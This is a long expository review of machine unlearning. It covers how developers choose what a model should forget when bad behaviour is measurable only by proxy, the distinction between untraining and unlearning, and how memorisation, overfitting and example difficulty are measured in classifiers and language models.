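# Deciding what a trained model should lose when undesirable behaviour can be measured only by proxy

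## What it means for a model to lose a behaviour

A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure runs through examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the right ones. Image classifiers, which label pictures, and large language models, which produce text a fragment at a time, are both trained this way.

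A trained model sometimes does things its developers do not want, such as reciting a private address, giving usable instructions for a weapon, or insulting people. Retraining from scratch on better data would often fix the problem, but for a large model that costs far too much to do after every complaint, so researchers look for ways to change the existing weights instead. This is usually called "machine unlearning", a term that goes back to Cao and Yang in 2015. Whatever the method, someone first has to decide what the model should lose. Developers often cannot specify this exactly and can only measure something they hope goes along with it.

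### A classifier with one bad label

A developer building a classifier to sort photographs into cats and chairs might have 1,000 labelled photographs, train on 800 and hold back 200. Training, in the strict sense, means reducing the error on those 800. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "learning" for reducing the error on the whole population of photographs that the 800 came from. Success on photographs outside the training data is called generalisation, and the developer measures it on the 200 held-back photographs.

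Suppose that one of the 800 shows a cat but is labelled "chair" (the example is theirs). After enough training, the model answers "chair" for this photograph. If the developer had left the photograph out, the model would have answered "cat", as it does for every other cat. The model has memorised the photograph, meaning that it gives the labelled answer only because the photograph was in the training data. The memorisation score is the chance of the labelled answer with the example in training minus the chance with it left out. It would be close to 1 for this photograph and close to 0 for an ordinary tabby among hundreds of others.

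Overfitting is different from memorisation, although people often mention the two together. A model overfits when further training improves its results on the 800 training photographs but worsens its results on the 200 held-out ones. A model can memorise one odd photograph without doing measurably worse on the held-out ones.

The developer wants the model to lose the effect of wrong labels, which is the target. She does not know which labels are wrong, but she can compute memorisation scores and treat the examples with high scores as suspects. The score is then a proxy, a quantity she can measure in place of the target. The mislabelled cat will score high, but so will the only hairless cat in the collection, even though its label is correct, because the model could not have classified it correctly without training on it. If she acts on the proxy alone, her model will get worse at recognising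 hairless cats.

Removal methods usually take two sets of examples, a forget set showing what the model should lose and a retain set showing what it should keep. Here the suspects would make up the forget set and the other photographs the retain set.

### Is bad behaviour easier to define than good?

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) took roughly this developer's route in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. They wanted classifiers to generalise better, and used the features associated with memorised examples as a proxy for undesirable information, though they noted that they did not mean such examples should go unlearned. They conclude with a general reason for optimism, which is that identifying and suppressing bad behaviour is often easier than specifying good behaviour. But they also write that what is undesirable "depends on the task at hand", and they need a new definition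 when they move beyond image classification. For networks that have to develop a language for coloured shapes, the undesirable thing is a code whose symbols have no consistent meaning.

The two statements are compatible, but the dependence on the task leaves much less reason for optimism, because someone has to know what good performance on a task looks like before they can say what counts as bad.

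Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes the boldest version of the optimistic case. Cheng argues that a prohibition either applies or does not, that its validity does not depend on other prohibitions, that people can check it on its own, and that it stays the same across contexts. Preferences, in Cheng's view, have none of these properties. For example, the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise, which affects what counts as helpful, which interacts with what counts as concise, and so on without end. Cheng also argues that each new prohibition rules out more possible answers without readmitting any, until almost any remaining answer is acceptable. The paper cites experiments on maths problems in which only penalising wrong answers worked as well as standard training, but offers no new experiments.

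An experimenter who deliberately changes a cat's label to "chair" knows which example is bad and that the right answer is "cat", no matter who asks. The experimenter can also train a second model without the change to see what the first one should become.

*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Stephen Casper, posting as scasper, 2023) gives dishonesty and manipulation as examples of what a language model should lose. A reader, RogerDearnaley, replied that the model should ideally still understand both and notice when a human tries them on it, for instance by telling a story about a dead grandmother to coax out forbidden material. RogerDearnaley described recognising deceit and practising it as separate but overlapping skills, and found it hard to see how anyone could filter training text to harm only the ability to deceive.

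*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model produce less toxic text but also made it worse at identifying such text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead. They trained copies of a small language model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, from none up to 25% of the mix. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxicity but, without further intervention, also produced more toxic text. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations as they generated text, models trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic than the model trained on none. The benefit held only up to a point, and the researchers call 25% an exaggerated amount that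 they do not recommend.

These models are small, and toxicity differs from manipulation. Still, the models learned both to produce toxic language and to recognise it from the same text, and it is hard to see why the two abilities would be easier to separate for manipulation.

So "do not manipulate" does depend on other things, because whoever wants to remove manipulation from a model has to say which neighbouring abilities stay. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, collect further cases where it is unclear how much to remove. Removing help with bomb-making could mean removing step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well. If a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to the man's life, the novels, quotations from them, or discussion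 of the adaptations. Cheng counts instructions for violence among the prohibitions that people can simply list. That may well be right for judging one finished answer, but it is harder to decide what should be missing from the weights.

Another problem is that a model that refuses every request violates no prohibition on content. Cheng partly concedes this, granting that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions. Cheng relies on the model's existing competence to produce good responses within the prohibitions, but clumsily removing a behaviour damages that competence.

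Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measure how much the boundary matters in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They observe that the forget set is finite, while the model should keep everything else it knows, so in practice the retain set determines what the model forgets. In one test, they tried to make a small Llama language model forget the Challenger disaster, the 1986 loss of an American space shuttle. The model was supposed to keep other facts about the same shuttle, facts about the Columbia disaster, the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean, and answers to questions that merely sound similar, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

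They ran the same removal methods with an existing set of training examples and with their own set, which marks this boundary much more finely. One method, GradDiff, lowers the probability of the forget answers while training on the retain answers. Before removal, the model revealed every target fact under at least one phrasing. GradDiff reduced that to 16% of the facts with the existing examples and 4% with the new ones. Accuracy on the material to keep fell from 51.1% to 23.8% with the existing examples, but only to 45.2% with the new ones. The improvement came from the better examples. But RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on forget examples, left every fact recoverable with either set.

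### Facts, skills and tendencies

"Behaviour" covers very different things, which is part of the difficulty. scasper's post divides what a model might lose into facts, such as the ingredients and steps for a weapon; tendencies, such as being manipulative; and skills, such as writing certain kinds of code. scasper added skills after a reader, Thomas Kwa, remarked that GPT-4's knowledge of coding does not reduce to a list of facts but still seems removable.

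Facts are the easiest to write down, since many of them are a relation between two named things, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). But removing one fact can also affect others. A progress report posted online, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, describes training a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The training also made the model less likely to give "Rome" as the capital of Italy, with an effect about 75% as strong. The effect hardly carried over to languages in other alphabets, and the researchers suspect that the model was mostly unlearning the English word "capital". Other facts can't be removed by deleting a single document. As aog, another reader of Casper's post, pointed out, a model might work out how to conduct a cyberattack from ordinary computer science textbooks that are each harmless.

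The overlap is worse for skills. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports an attempt to remove some branches of mathematics from a model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check. The forget set held 150 problems in counting and probability, geometry and number theory. The researchers checked for damage on 200 problems from other branches and 256 school-level word problems. Pushing the weights away from the correct answers lowered the score on the forget set, but it also lowered scores by more than ten points on the other branches and over six on the word problems. The researchers then added a term to protect the retain examples. At a strength that preserved the model's other abilities, the number of forget problems it solved fell only from 45 to 44.

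With tendencies, it is unclear whether there is anything to delete. In the discussion under the progress report, a commenter asked its author what information removing "evilness" would remove. If the aim is a model that never tries anything nasty, that concerns its behaviour, which ordinary training with penalties already addresses. If the aim is to remove something from the weights, it is unclear what that is and which examples would go into the forget set. The author replied that behaviour that is merely suppressed tends to return when later training disturbs the model, so a removal that withstands low-effort attempts to restore the behaviour would be worth having. That is a fair reason to want more than suppression, but it doesn't settle what the forget set would contain, and the author conceded that the word "unlearning" might mislead people here.

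A method designed for one kind of target does not necessarily work on another. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to remove dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, and toxic language, from four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. For the knowledge, they used a variant of RMU, which pushes a model's activations on the text to be forgotten towards a random direction and holds its activations on other text in place. The same objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

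They then designed an objective for toxicity itself. They trained a simple detector at each of several layers to find the direction in the activations that best separates toxic from harmless text, and penalised the model for activations along that direction. Toxicity fell by 6–24%. The directions differed a lot between layers, so no single direction would have worked across the whole network.

Some of that gap may come from the number of layers changed. The toxicity version changed nine layers, and in a test on one of the models, changing only one or two left toxicity close to where it started. The knowledge recipe also failed badly on Llama, scoring zero on the paper's combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, where the untouched model scored 0.29. These results make a method's record on dangerous knowledge poor evidence that it will work on a tendency, though two targets on four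 small models are too few to establish a general rule about facts and tendencies.

What counts as failure also depends on the purpose of the removal. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the characteristic failure when the purpose is safety, and harm that shifts to other groups when it is to correct biases or label errors.

### Untraining and unlearning

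A developer who has a target and a forget set could still want either of two results. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been calling both "unlearning", and propose a separate word for each.

D denotes the training data, S the forget set, and A(D) the model that the training procedure A produces from D. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so A(D) represents a distribution over possible models.

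Untraining removes only the influence of the particular examples in S. The reference model, the one that the result should match, is A(D∖S): a model trained from scratch on everything except S. A removal method U starts from the finished model and tries to reach the same place more cheaply. The standard definition, due to Neel and colleagues, demands that for every set R of possible weights

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

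and that the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the removal is indistinguishable from retraining. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Unlearning removes the whole pattern, concept or behaviour that the forget set S illustrates. Let S_full be the set of all examples in D that show the behaviour, including those in S. The reference model is now A(D∖S_full), which never trained on any instance of the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch of a definition and leave open how to measure closeness to the reference model. If S contains every example of the behaviour in D, untraining and unlearning are the same task.

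Their example is a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars. The forget set contains two circles and one star, and the original model classifies every shape correctly.

| Examples | Original model | After untraining | After unlearning "circle or star" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two circles in the forget set | right | right | wrong |
| All other circles | right | right | wrong |
| The star in the forget set | right | wrong | wrong |
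| The remaining stars | right | right | wrong |
| Other shapes | right | right | right |

A model trained without those two circles still gets them right, because it learns about circles from all the others. The star has few others like it, so a model trained without it gets it wrong. The reference model still gets the remaining stars right because it trains on them. Untraining this forget set correctly therefore produces a mistake on only one of its three examples, which somebody checking for mistakes might well take as a sign that the method was broken.

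In the picture, the unlearning column is based on the assumption that a model trained without circles or stars gets all of them wrong. A real model might guess some of them correctly from related shapes, and the unlearned model should then get those right too.

A partial forget set does not fix the behaviour uniquely, because the same examples can fit several descriptions. If the set contains two circles and a star, the behaviour could be "being a circle or a star", "being symmetrical", or, if the three happen to be small, "being small". Each reading gives a different S_full and so a different reference model. Similarly, in the cat classifier, ten cats labelled "chair" might stand for all mislabelled cats, everything that one careless annotator labelled, or cats sitting on chairs. The reference model also loses the annotator's correct labels under the second reading, and many correctly labelled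 cats under the third.

A removal method given only those ten photographs cannot determine which reading was intended. A retain set with correctly labelled cats on chairs would at least rule out one of the readings. Unlearning methods tend to perform poorly when the forget set contains only some of the data that should be removed, as Goel and colleagues found with corrupted data in 2024.

The two tasks differ most for examples that the model has barely memorised. If the cat classifier was trained on photographs of 400 ordinary cats, and 20 of them make up the forget set, it might classify each of the 20 correctly about 99% of the time, and would do so even if that photograph had been left out of training. The reference for untraining is trained on the other 380 and recognises the 20 about as well, so leaving the weights alone is already nearly perfect untraining. Unlearning "cat" uses the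 same forget set, but its reference has never trained on a cat, so the model has to lose half of what it does to match it.

Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model. Untraining one example from such a model takes no work, but unlearning a concept would take a lot. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows, because a bound of ε for one example becomes kε for k examples. A comfortably small ε of 0.1 becomes 2 for 20 photographs, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about seven.

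The argument about barely memorised examples has a limit, because the memorisation score leaves out only one example at a time. If the same mislabelled cat is in the data twice, each copy gets a low score, since the model can learn the wrong answer from the other. Untraining both together would change the model. A low score means there is nothing to untrain only when enough similar examples remain outside the forget set.

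The right test also depends on whether the task is untraining or unlearning. A membership inference attack is a method for inferring whether a given example was in a model's training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is evidence that untraining worked. It is very weak evidence that unlearning worked, because the model may still have learned the behaviour from examples outside the forget set.

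### Objections and a rival vocabulary

Triantafillou and colleagues answer two objections. One is that the field already makes this distinction with the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". They reply that nobody has settled whether those terms describe a method's input or its result. Feeding particular data points to a removal method can have no effect, remove the influence of only those points, or remove an entire concept, and it is unclear whether "data unlearning" covers all three cases. Their reply seems right, and the circles and the star support it.

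The other objection is that researchers don't need a shared vocabulary as long as each paper states clearly which problem it studies. They reply that common definitions would speed up progress, because researchers could share insights and choose suitable methods and metrics. This reply is weaker, because they also call on researchers to state precisely which problem they are working on, which is most of what the objector wanted.

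Yoon and colleagues propose using the words in nearly the opposite way to Triantafillou and colleagues. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and would call everything else suppression, editing, alignment or the like. In their view, a request like "forget harmful behaviour" is a policy about what the model should do, and no set of training examples defines it. Because two papers from the same year use the same word for different tasks, readers need to check which reference model was used, if any, before accepting a claim that a method achieved "unlearning".

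Yoon and colleagues also point out that matching a reference model can mean losing a useful skill. Suppose a company trained its model on another company's worked maths solutions without permission and now has to delete them. If a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at maths, the corrected model has to be worse too. A method that blocks the original questions but keeps the skill has not removed the solutions' influence. They answer the complaint that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison by saying that the developer should name the best available substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a saved copy of the model from before the data went in.

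"Untraining" and "unlearning" are the more useful vocabulary for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because they give at least some behaviours their own reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues describe two limits. An ability like detecting edges in images may arise from many different training examples, with no natural subset to leave out. And people who work on large language models often do not control the training data or know which examples gave rise to a behaviour.

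For manipulation, S_full would include novels, trial reports and warnings about fraud. A model trained without them might manipulate less, but if the toxicity results carry over, it would also be worse at noticing manipulation. Even a perfect match to this reference model would then have a flaw the developer did not want. She therefore has to describe directly the behaviour she wants, which is the kind of policy decision Yoon and colleagues have in mind.

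*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) requires such a description to specify the scope of the removal and how the model should respond afterwards. People tend to forget the response. Peleg and colleagues found that methods that only suppress the old answer can leave the model producing gibberish or harmful fabrications about a real celebrity. For manipulation, the developer might write that the model does not use false urgency or flattery to change a user's decision, including in role-play and in other languages. The developer might add that the model still identifies such tactics in a text as reliably as before, still writes a persuasive essay on request, and declines to write a manipulative message and gives its reason.

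## Measuring memorisation and overfitting

A written description of the unwanted behaviour does not tell the developer which training examples to act on. For that she needs something she can compute, and the memorisation score is the most carefully defined candidate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced it for classifiers. For a training procedure A, a dataset D and a training example i with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

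mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with f trained on D without i]

where f is the trained model. Each probability is the share of models that give the labelled answer when the developer repeats the training many times. With invented numbers, three photographs might come out like this:

| Photograph | Labelled answer if included | Labelled answer if left out | Score |
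|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A hairless cat, correctly labelled | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A cat labelled "chair" | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5, and both the hairless cat and the mislabelled cat would qualify. With the numbers chosen here, a cut-off of 0.8 would separate them, but a correctly labelled photograph of a still stranger animal, which the model never recognises without training on it, would score as high as the mislabelled cat. So a high score does not show whether the memorised answer is bad.

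Real photographs show the same mixture. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) inspected examples with high memorisation scores and found unusual but valid pictures alongside outliers and mislabelled ones. About 32% of the training examples in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 0.3 or more. Feldman describes mislabelling in such datasets as infrequent, so a developer who removed all of these examples would mostly be removing correctly labelled ones.

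### What the score costs

To estimate one of these probabilities with a standard error of 0.1, the developer needs on the order of 100 trained models, and must train a separate set without each photograph. For 50,000 photographs, that is about five million training runs.

Feldman and Zhang avoided this by leaving out many photographs at once. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each photograph is in the training data of about 2,800 models and missing from about 1,200, and the difference between the two groups' success rates on it estimates its score. The same 4,000 models can be used to score every photograph. Strictly, this estimates the score for training on 70% of the data, where there are fewer similar photographs to help the model classify a rare one.

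They also tried training the whole network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorised photographs, presumably because the earlier layers had already trained on the photographs each subset left out.

Influence functions also avoid retraining. They use the model's error function to estimate how the model would change without a given example. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out that deep networks violate the assumptions behind these estimates, and that the estimates often correlate poorly with the results of actually leaving examples out. They recommend retraining when resources allow.

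### Cheaper substitutes

Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, compared six substitutes for the memorisation score that need at most a few extra computations during or after a single training run. (This is Peter Triantafillou, not Eleni Triantafillou, who proposed the word "untraining".) They used Spearman correlation to measure how closely each substitute's ranking of photographs matches the ranking by memorisation score. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation, so 1 means the two orders are identical or exactly reversed, and 0 means they have no consistent relation. Each cell gives the figure for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and then the figure for CIFAR-100.

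| Substitute | What it measures | Correlation | Time, as a share of one full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the labelled answer, averaged over training | 0.80 / 0.91 | 17% / 8% |
| Maximum confidence | Probability of the model's favourite answer, averaged over training | 0.76 / 0.87 | 20% / 9% |
| Entropy | How spread out the model's probabilities are, averaged over training | 0.75 / 0.80 | 27% / 12% |
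| Binary accuracy | How often the model is right during training | 0.71 / 0.89 | 17% / 7% |
| Holdout retraining | How much the model's answer changes after further training on unseen data | 0.67 / 0.62 | 16% / 3% |
| Loss curvature | How sensitive the error is to small changes in the image, averaged over training | 0.69 / 0.70 | 197% / 243% |

Confidence works well as a proxy for memorisation because a model usually learns a typical photograph early and a memorised one late. Computing it for CIFAR-100 took eight and a half minutes, whereas the reported figures imply that the memorisation scores themselves would take roughly eight months. Loss curvature is hard to justify for untraining because computing it takes about twice as long as retraining without the forget set, which would already solve the problem perfectly. Several of these quantities are also used to measure example difficulty.

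Zhao and Triantafillou then used three of the substitutes in a removal experiment. Their reference is a model retrained without the forget set, so the task they call unlearning is untraining. They sorted 3,000 photographs into low, middle and high groups of 1,000 and removed one group after another. Their score is the product of three factors, one each for the forget set, the retain set and new test photographs. Each factor is 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the model after removal and the retrained model, so a perfect match gives 1.

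The removal method NegGrad+ raises the error on the forget set while training on the retain set. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.879 when it removed all 3,000 photographs at once and 0.966 when it removed them in groups sorted by holdout retraining. It scored only 0.707 with random groups, so the benefit came from the sorting. Across all the experiments, sorting improved the match in accuracy by up to 30% and a similar measure of privacy by up to 46%, though some combinations gained nothing and no proxy was best in every case.

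Oddly, holdout retraining, which correlates least with the memorisation score on CIFAR-10, gave better accuracy results there than the score itself in most cases. That would suggest a proxy can be useful without closely tracking the quantity it replaces, but each proxy also determined which 3,000 photographs made up the forget set, so the comparison is not quite fair. The experiments also don't establish whether any of these measures can find undesirable content. They show only that sorting helps to remove photographs that somebody has already decided to remove.

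### Memorisation in language models

The most direct test of memorisation in a language model is to give it the beginning of a training passage, called the prefix, and check whether it produces the next part, the suffix, word for word. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, used prefixes of 12, 16 or 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and a suffix of 20. They had the model choose its most probable token at every step, a common method called greedy decoding.

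Greedy decoding can miss much of what a model has memorised. Suppose a model gives the correct first digit of a private phone number a probability of 0.45 and a wrong digit 0.55, but always completes the number correctly after the correct first digit. A greedy test never produces the number, but random sampling produces it in 45% of attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, reports that greedy decoding misses large amounts of memorised text that researchers can find by calculating the probability of the whole suffix.

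Measuring memorisation by recitation also counts text that the model could have produced without memorising it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do without having trained on that exact string.

A model can complete predictable text without having memorised it, so a memorisation test should also be run on comparable text that the model did not train on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) formalises this comparison. With 999 such control passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, a training passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than the tenth most probable control. In the paper's tests on Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed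 7.5% of ten-token suffixes from its training data and about 1.8% of those from comparable articles outside it. Predictable text therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

Models sometimes reproduce text they never trained on, and critics had argued that this makes recitation unreliable evidence. Cooper and colleagues agree that this happens but reject the conclusion, because the controls show how often it does. It is hard, though, to find controls that really are comparable. *FictionalQA* (2025) avoids the problem by using invented documents. A model trained on some of them completed almost none of the others at any stage of training, so successful completions of the training documents are good evidence of memorisation.

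Failing a recitation test is much weaker evidence. For 50-token suffixes from books, Cooper and colleagues found that predictability could not explain Llama 3.1 70B giving a passage a probability above a threshold of 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore count as memorised, although in practice nobody could sample it. They reserve "extractable memorization" for passages that exceed the threshold and that a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce. Exact matching also misses paraphrases and text that the model assembles from overlapping fragments. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes such assembled text as a form of memorisation that researchers have begun to measure separately.

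Counterfactual memorisation applies Feldman's idea to text. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, then compare how well models that trained on a document predict it with how well the other models do. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), in an experiment with 400 models this measure mostly picked out unconventional text, such as passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual pages.

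These are often different passages from the ones a model recites. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) explains that recitation is strongly correlated with the number of near-copies in the training data. A document with many near-copies gets a low counterfactual score, like the mislabelled cat that was in the data twice. A model could therefore easily recite a famous speech whose score is close to zero, and never output an obscure table whose score is high.

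Ghosh and colleagues show that different measures can rank strings in opposite orders within a single training run. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on strings from an artificial grammar, and followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. Under a fixed error threshold, which recitation tests in effect use, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The counterfactual measure reversed this order. The model could predict the frequent string well from other strings built by the same rules, so training on the string itself took longer to make a difference.

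They also propose a stricter measure, contextual memorisation, which counts a string as memorised only when the model predicts it better than it ever could without training on it. The ordinary counterfactual comparison uses models trained with and without the string at the same point in training, when the one without it may still be improving. It can therefore flag a string that the model would soon have predicted anyway, which matters to a developer who wants to keep general learning.

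Developers may be able to predict, with little compute, which passages a model will memorise during fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses the original model's error on each passage and how far that error drops after one training step. The original model already has very low error on some passages, so a developer who tests recitation only after fine-tuning may wrongly attribute the recitation of those passages to the fine-tuning.

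### How much a model can hold

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. They separate the information a model holds about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. To find the most a model can memorise, they train on random data, which has no pattern to learn and so rules out generalisation.

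Memorisation can be counted in bits by training a model on random strings. A symbol that is equally likely to be any of eight takes 3 bits to write down. If the trained model gives the correct symbol a probability of one half, only 1 more bit is needed to specify it, so the model has supplied the other 2. Adding up the supplied bits over a dataset gives the total memorised, which stops growing once the dataset is large enough. For GPT-style models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight, or around 450 megabytes for a billion weights. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached this limit, and then unintended memorisation fell as they began to generalise.

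The capacity estimate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and got 0.78 or 0.83 bits per weight, depending on how the researchers fitted the line. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts such as the capital of a country and got 2 bits. A developer can use a capacity estimate to show that a model is too small to have stored most of its training data, but she cannot use it to identify which passages the model did store, so it is no help in choosing a forget set.

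### Overfitting and memorisation come apart

Overfitting is far easier to measure than memorisation. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the gap between a model's average error on new data and its average error on the training data. A model that classifies 99% of its training photographs correctly and 80% of new ones has a gap of 19 percentage points.

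The gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data can grow without the model overfitting in the earlier sense of getting worse on new data. If further training raises the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 99% on the training photographs and from 78% to 80% on new ones, the gap grows from 12 points to 19 even though the classifier has improved on new photographs.

Feldman shows that the average memorisation score over the training examples equals the gap in accuracy, when both are averaged over possible datasets. A gap of 19 points therefore means an average score of about 0.19. But that could come from 19% of the photographs scoring 1 and the rest 0, or from every photograph scoring 0.19. If a model has memorised five medical records out of a million, they add at most five millionths to the gap. Usynin and colleagues reject the older practice of defining memorisation as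 the gap, partly because an average doesn't show which examples are responsible.

Models can also memorise training data well before their results on new data get worse. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights on Wikipedia text, and took overfitting to begin when predictions on held-out text first got worse. Larger models had generally memorised more of the training text by then. However, the paper counted a token as memorised whenever it was the model's top prediction, so its measure of memorisation is accuracy on the training data. Larger models also predict more tokens correctly in new text, so some of the increase with model size must be generalisation.

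The newer experiments by Slack and Al Moubayed are better evidence because they require exact recitation of 20 tokens. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples at a time. Recitation rose steeply in the first few passes through the data, often well before the models reached their best results on held-out text or on the task. Some of the recited text may have been stock phrases, which are common in their news data. Even so, a developer who stops training only once overfitting appears would often be too late to prevent recitation.

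They suggest watching for partial matches instead. Before a model recited a passage in full, its output usually already shared many runs of four to six tokens with that passage. Stopping training once the average share of matching runs reached 20% reduced recitation with little loss of performance.

In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), by contrast, models that write text by filling in masked characters began to copy training text just as their error on held-out text suddenly rose, so stopping training at that point prevented copying. However, the researchers looked for copies in text that the models generated freely, and did not prompt them with the beginnings of training passages. The difference from Slack and Al Moubayed's result may therefore be due to the test as much as to the kind of model.

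The connection with privacy is also only partial. Yeom and colleagues score a membership inference attack by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Against the classifier above, an attacker could say "yes" whenever the model gets a photograph right. The attacker would then say "yes" to 99% of the training photographs and 80% of the others, an advantage of 0.19, which is exactly the gap. So overfitting is enough to leak information about membership.

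Overfitting is not necessary for this kind of leakage, though. Yeom and colleagues altered a training procedure so that an attacker could tell exactly which examples the resulting models had trained on, whether or not they overfitted, with very little loss of accuracy. Because they made this change deliberately, the result shows that a small gap does not rule out leakage, but not how often ordinary training leaks in this way. The invented cat labelled "chair" illustrates a more ordinary concern. An attacker who guesses that the photograph was in the training set whenever the model calls it a chair has an advantage of 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.90 on that photograph, however small the average gap is.

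### Choosing a measure

For privacy, the choice of measure depends on what an outsider could learn. If the harm is revealing that someone's record was in the training data, the developer should estimate counterfactual scores for individual records or run membership attacks on each one. If the harm is disclosing an address, she should sample many answers and also ask for the address in different words. An address that appears on dozens of web pages can have a counterfactual score near zero, yet the model may still output it.

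When the concern is copyright, recitation tests should use probabilities as well as greedy decoding, with similar text from outside the training data as a control. A counterfactual score would be misleading here, because the passages a model is most likely to recite often have many copies in the training data.

The memorisation score ranks suspected label errors well, and average confidence during training is a reasonable substitute when training thousands of models is impractical. Someone still has to check the labels before these examples go into the forget set, or it will also include unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as hairless cats.

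To assess general quality, the developer should measure performance on new data directly, with separate results for rare kinds of example. The gap between training and test performance can help explain a poor result, but reducing it is not an improvement if the model does worse on the test photographs as well as the training ones.

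## Measuring how difficult an example is

Computing memorisation scores requires training thousands of models, so developers who want to rank their training examples often measure how hard each example is for the model to learn, which takes less computation. Researchers have proposed many such difficulty scores, mostly to find wrong labels, pick out rare cases or discard examples that add little. An example's difficulty depends on the rest of the training data and can also depend on the kind of network. For instance, a hairless cat is harder for a classifier to learn when the training data contain two hairless cats than when they contain two hundred.

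### Scores computed from the model's answers

Suppose the cat-and-chair classifier also has to recognise dogs. Early in training, it gives three photographs the following (invented) probabilities.

| Photograph | Label | Cat | Dog | Chair | Margin | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.12 |
| A hairless cat | cat | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
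| A cat labelled "chair" | chair | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.22 | 0.79 |

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest of the other logits. This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, which for the typical cat is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. A low margin indicates a difficult example, and a negative one means that the model gives another class a higher probability than the labelled one. Computing the margin takes one evaluation of the model per example. Its average over training, known as the area under the margin, takes almost no extra computation, because training computes the logits anyway.

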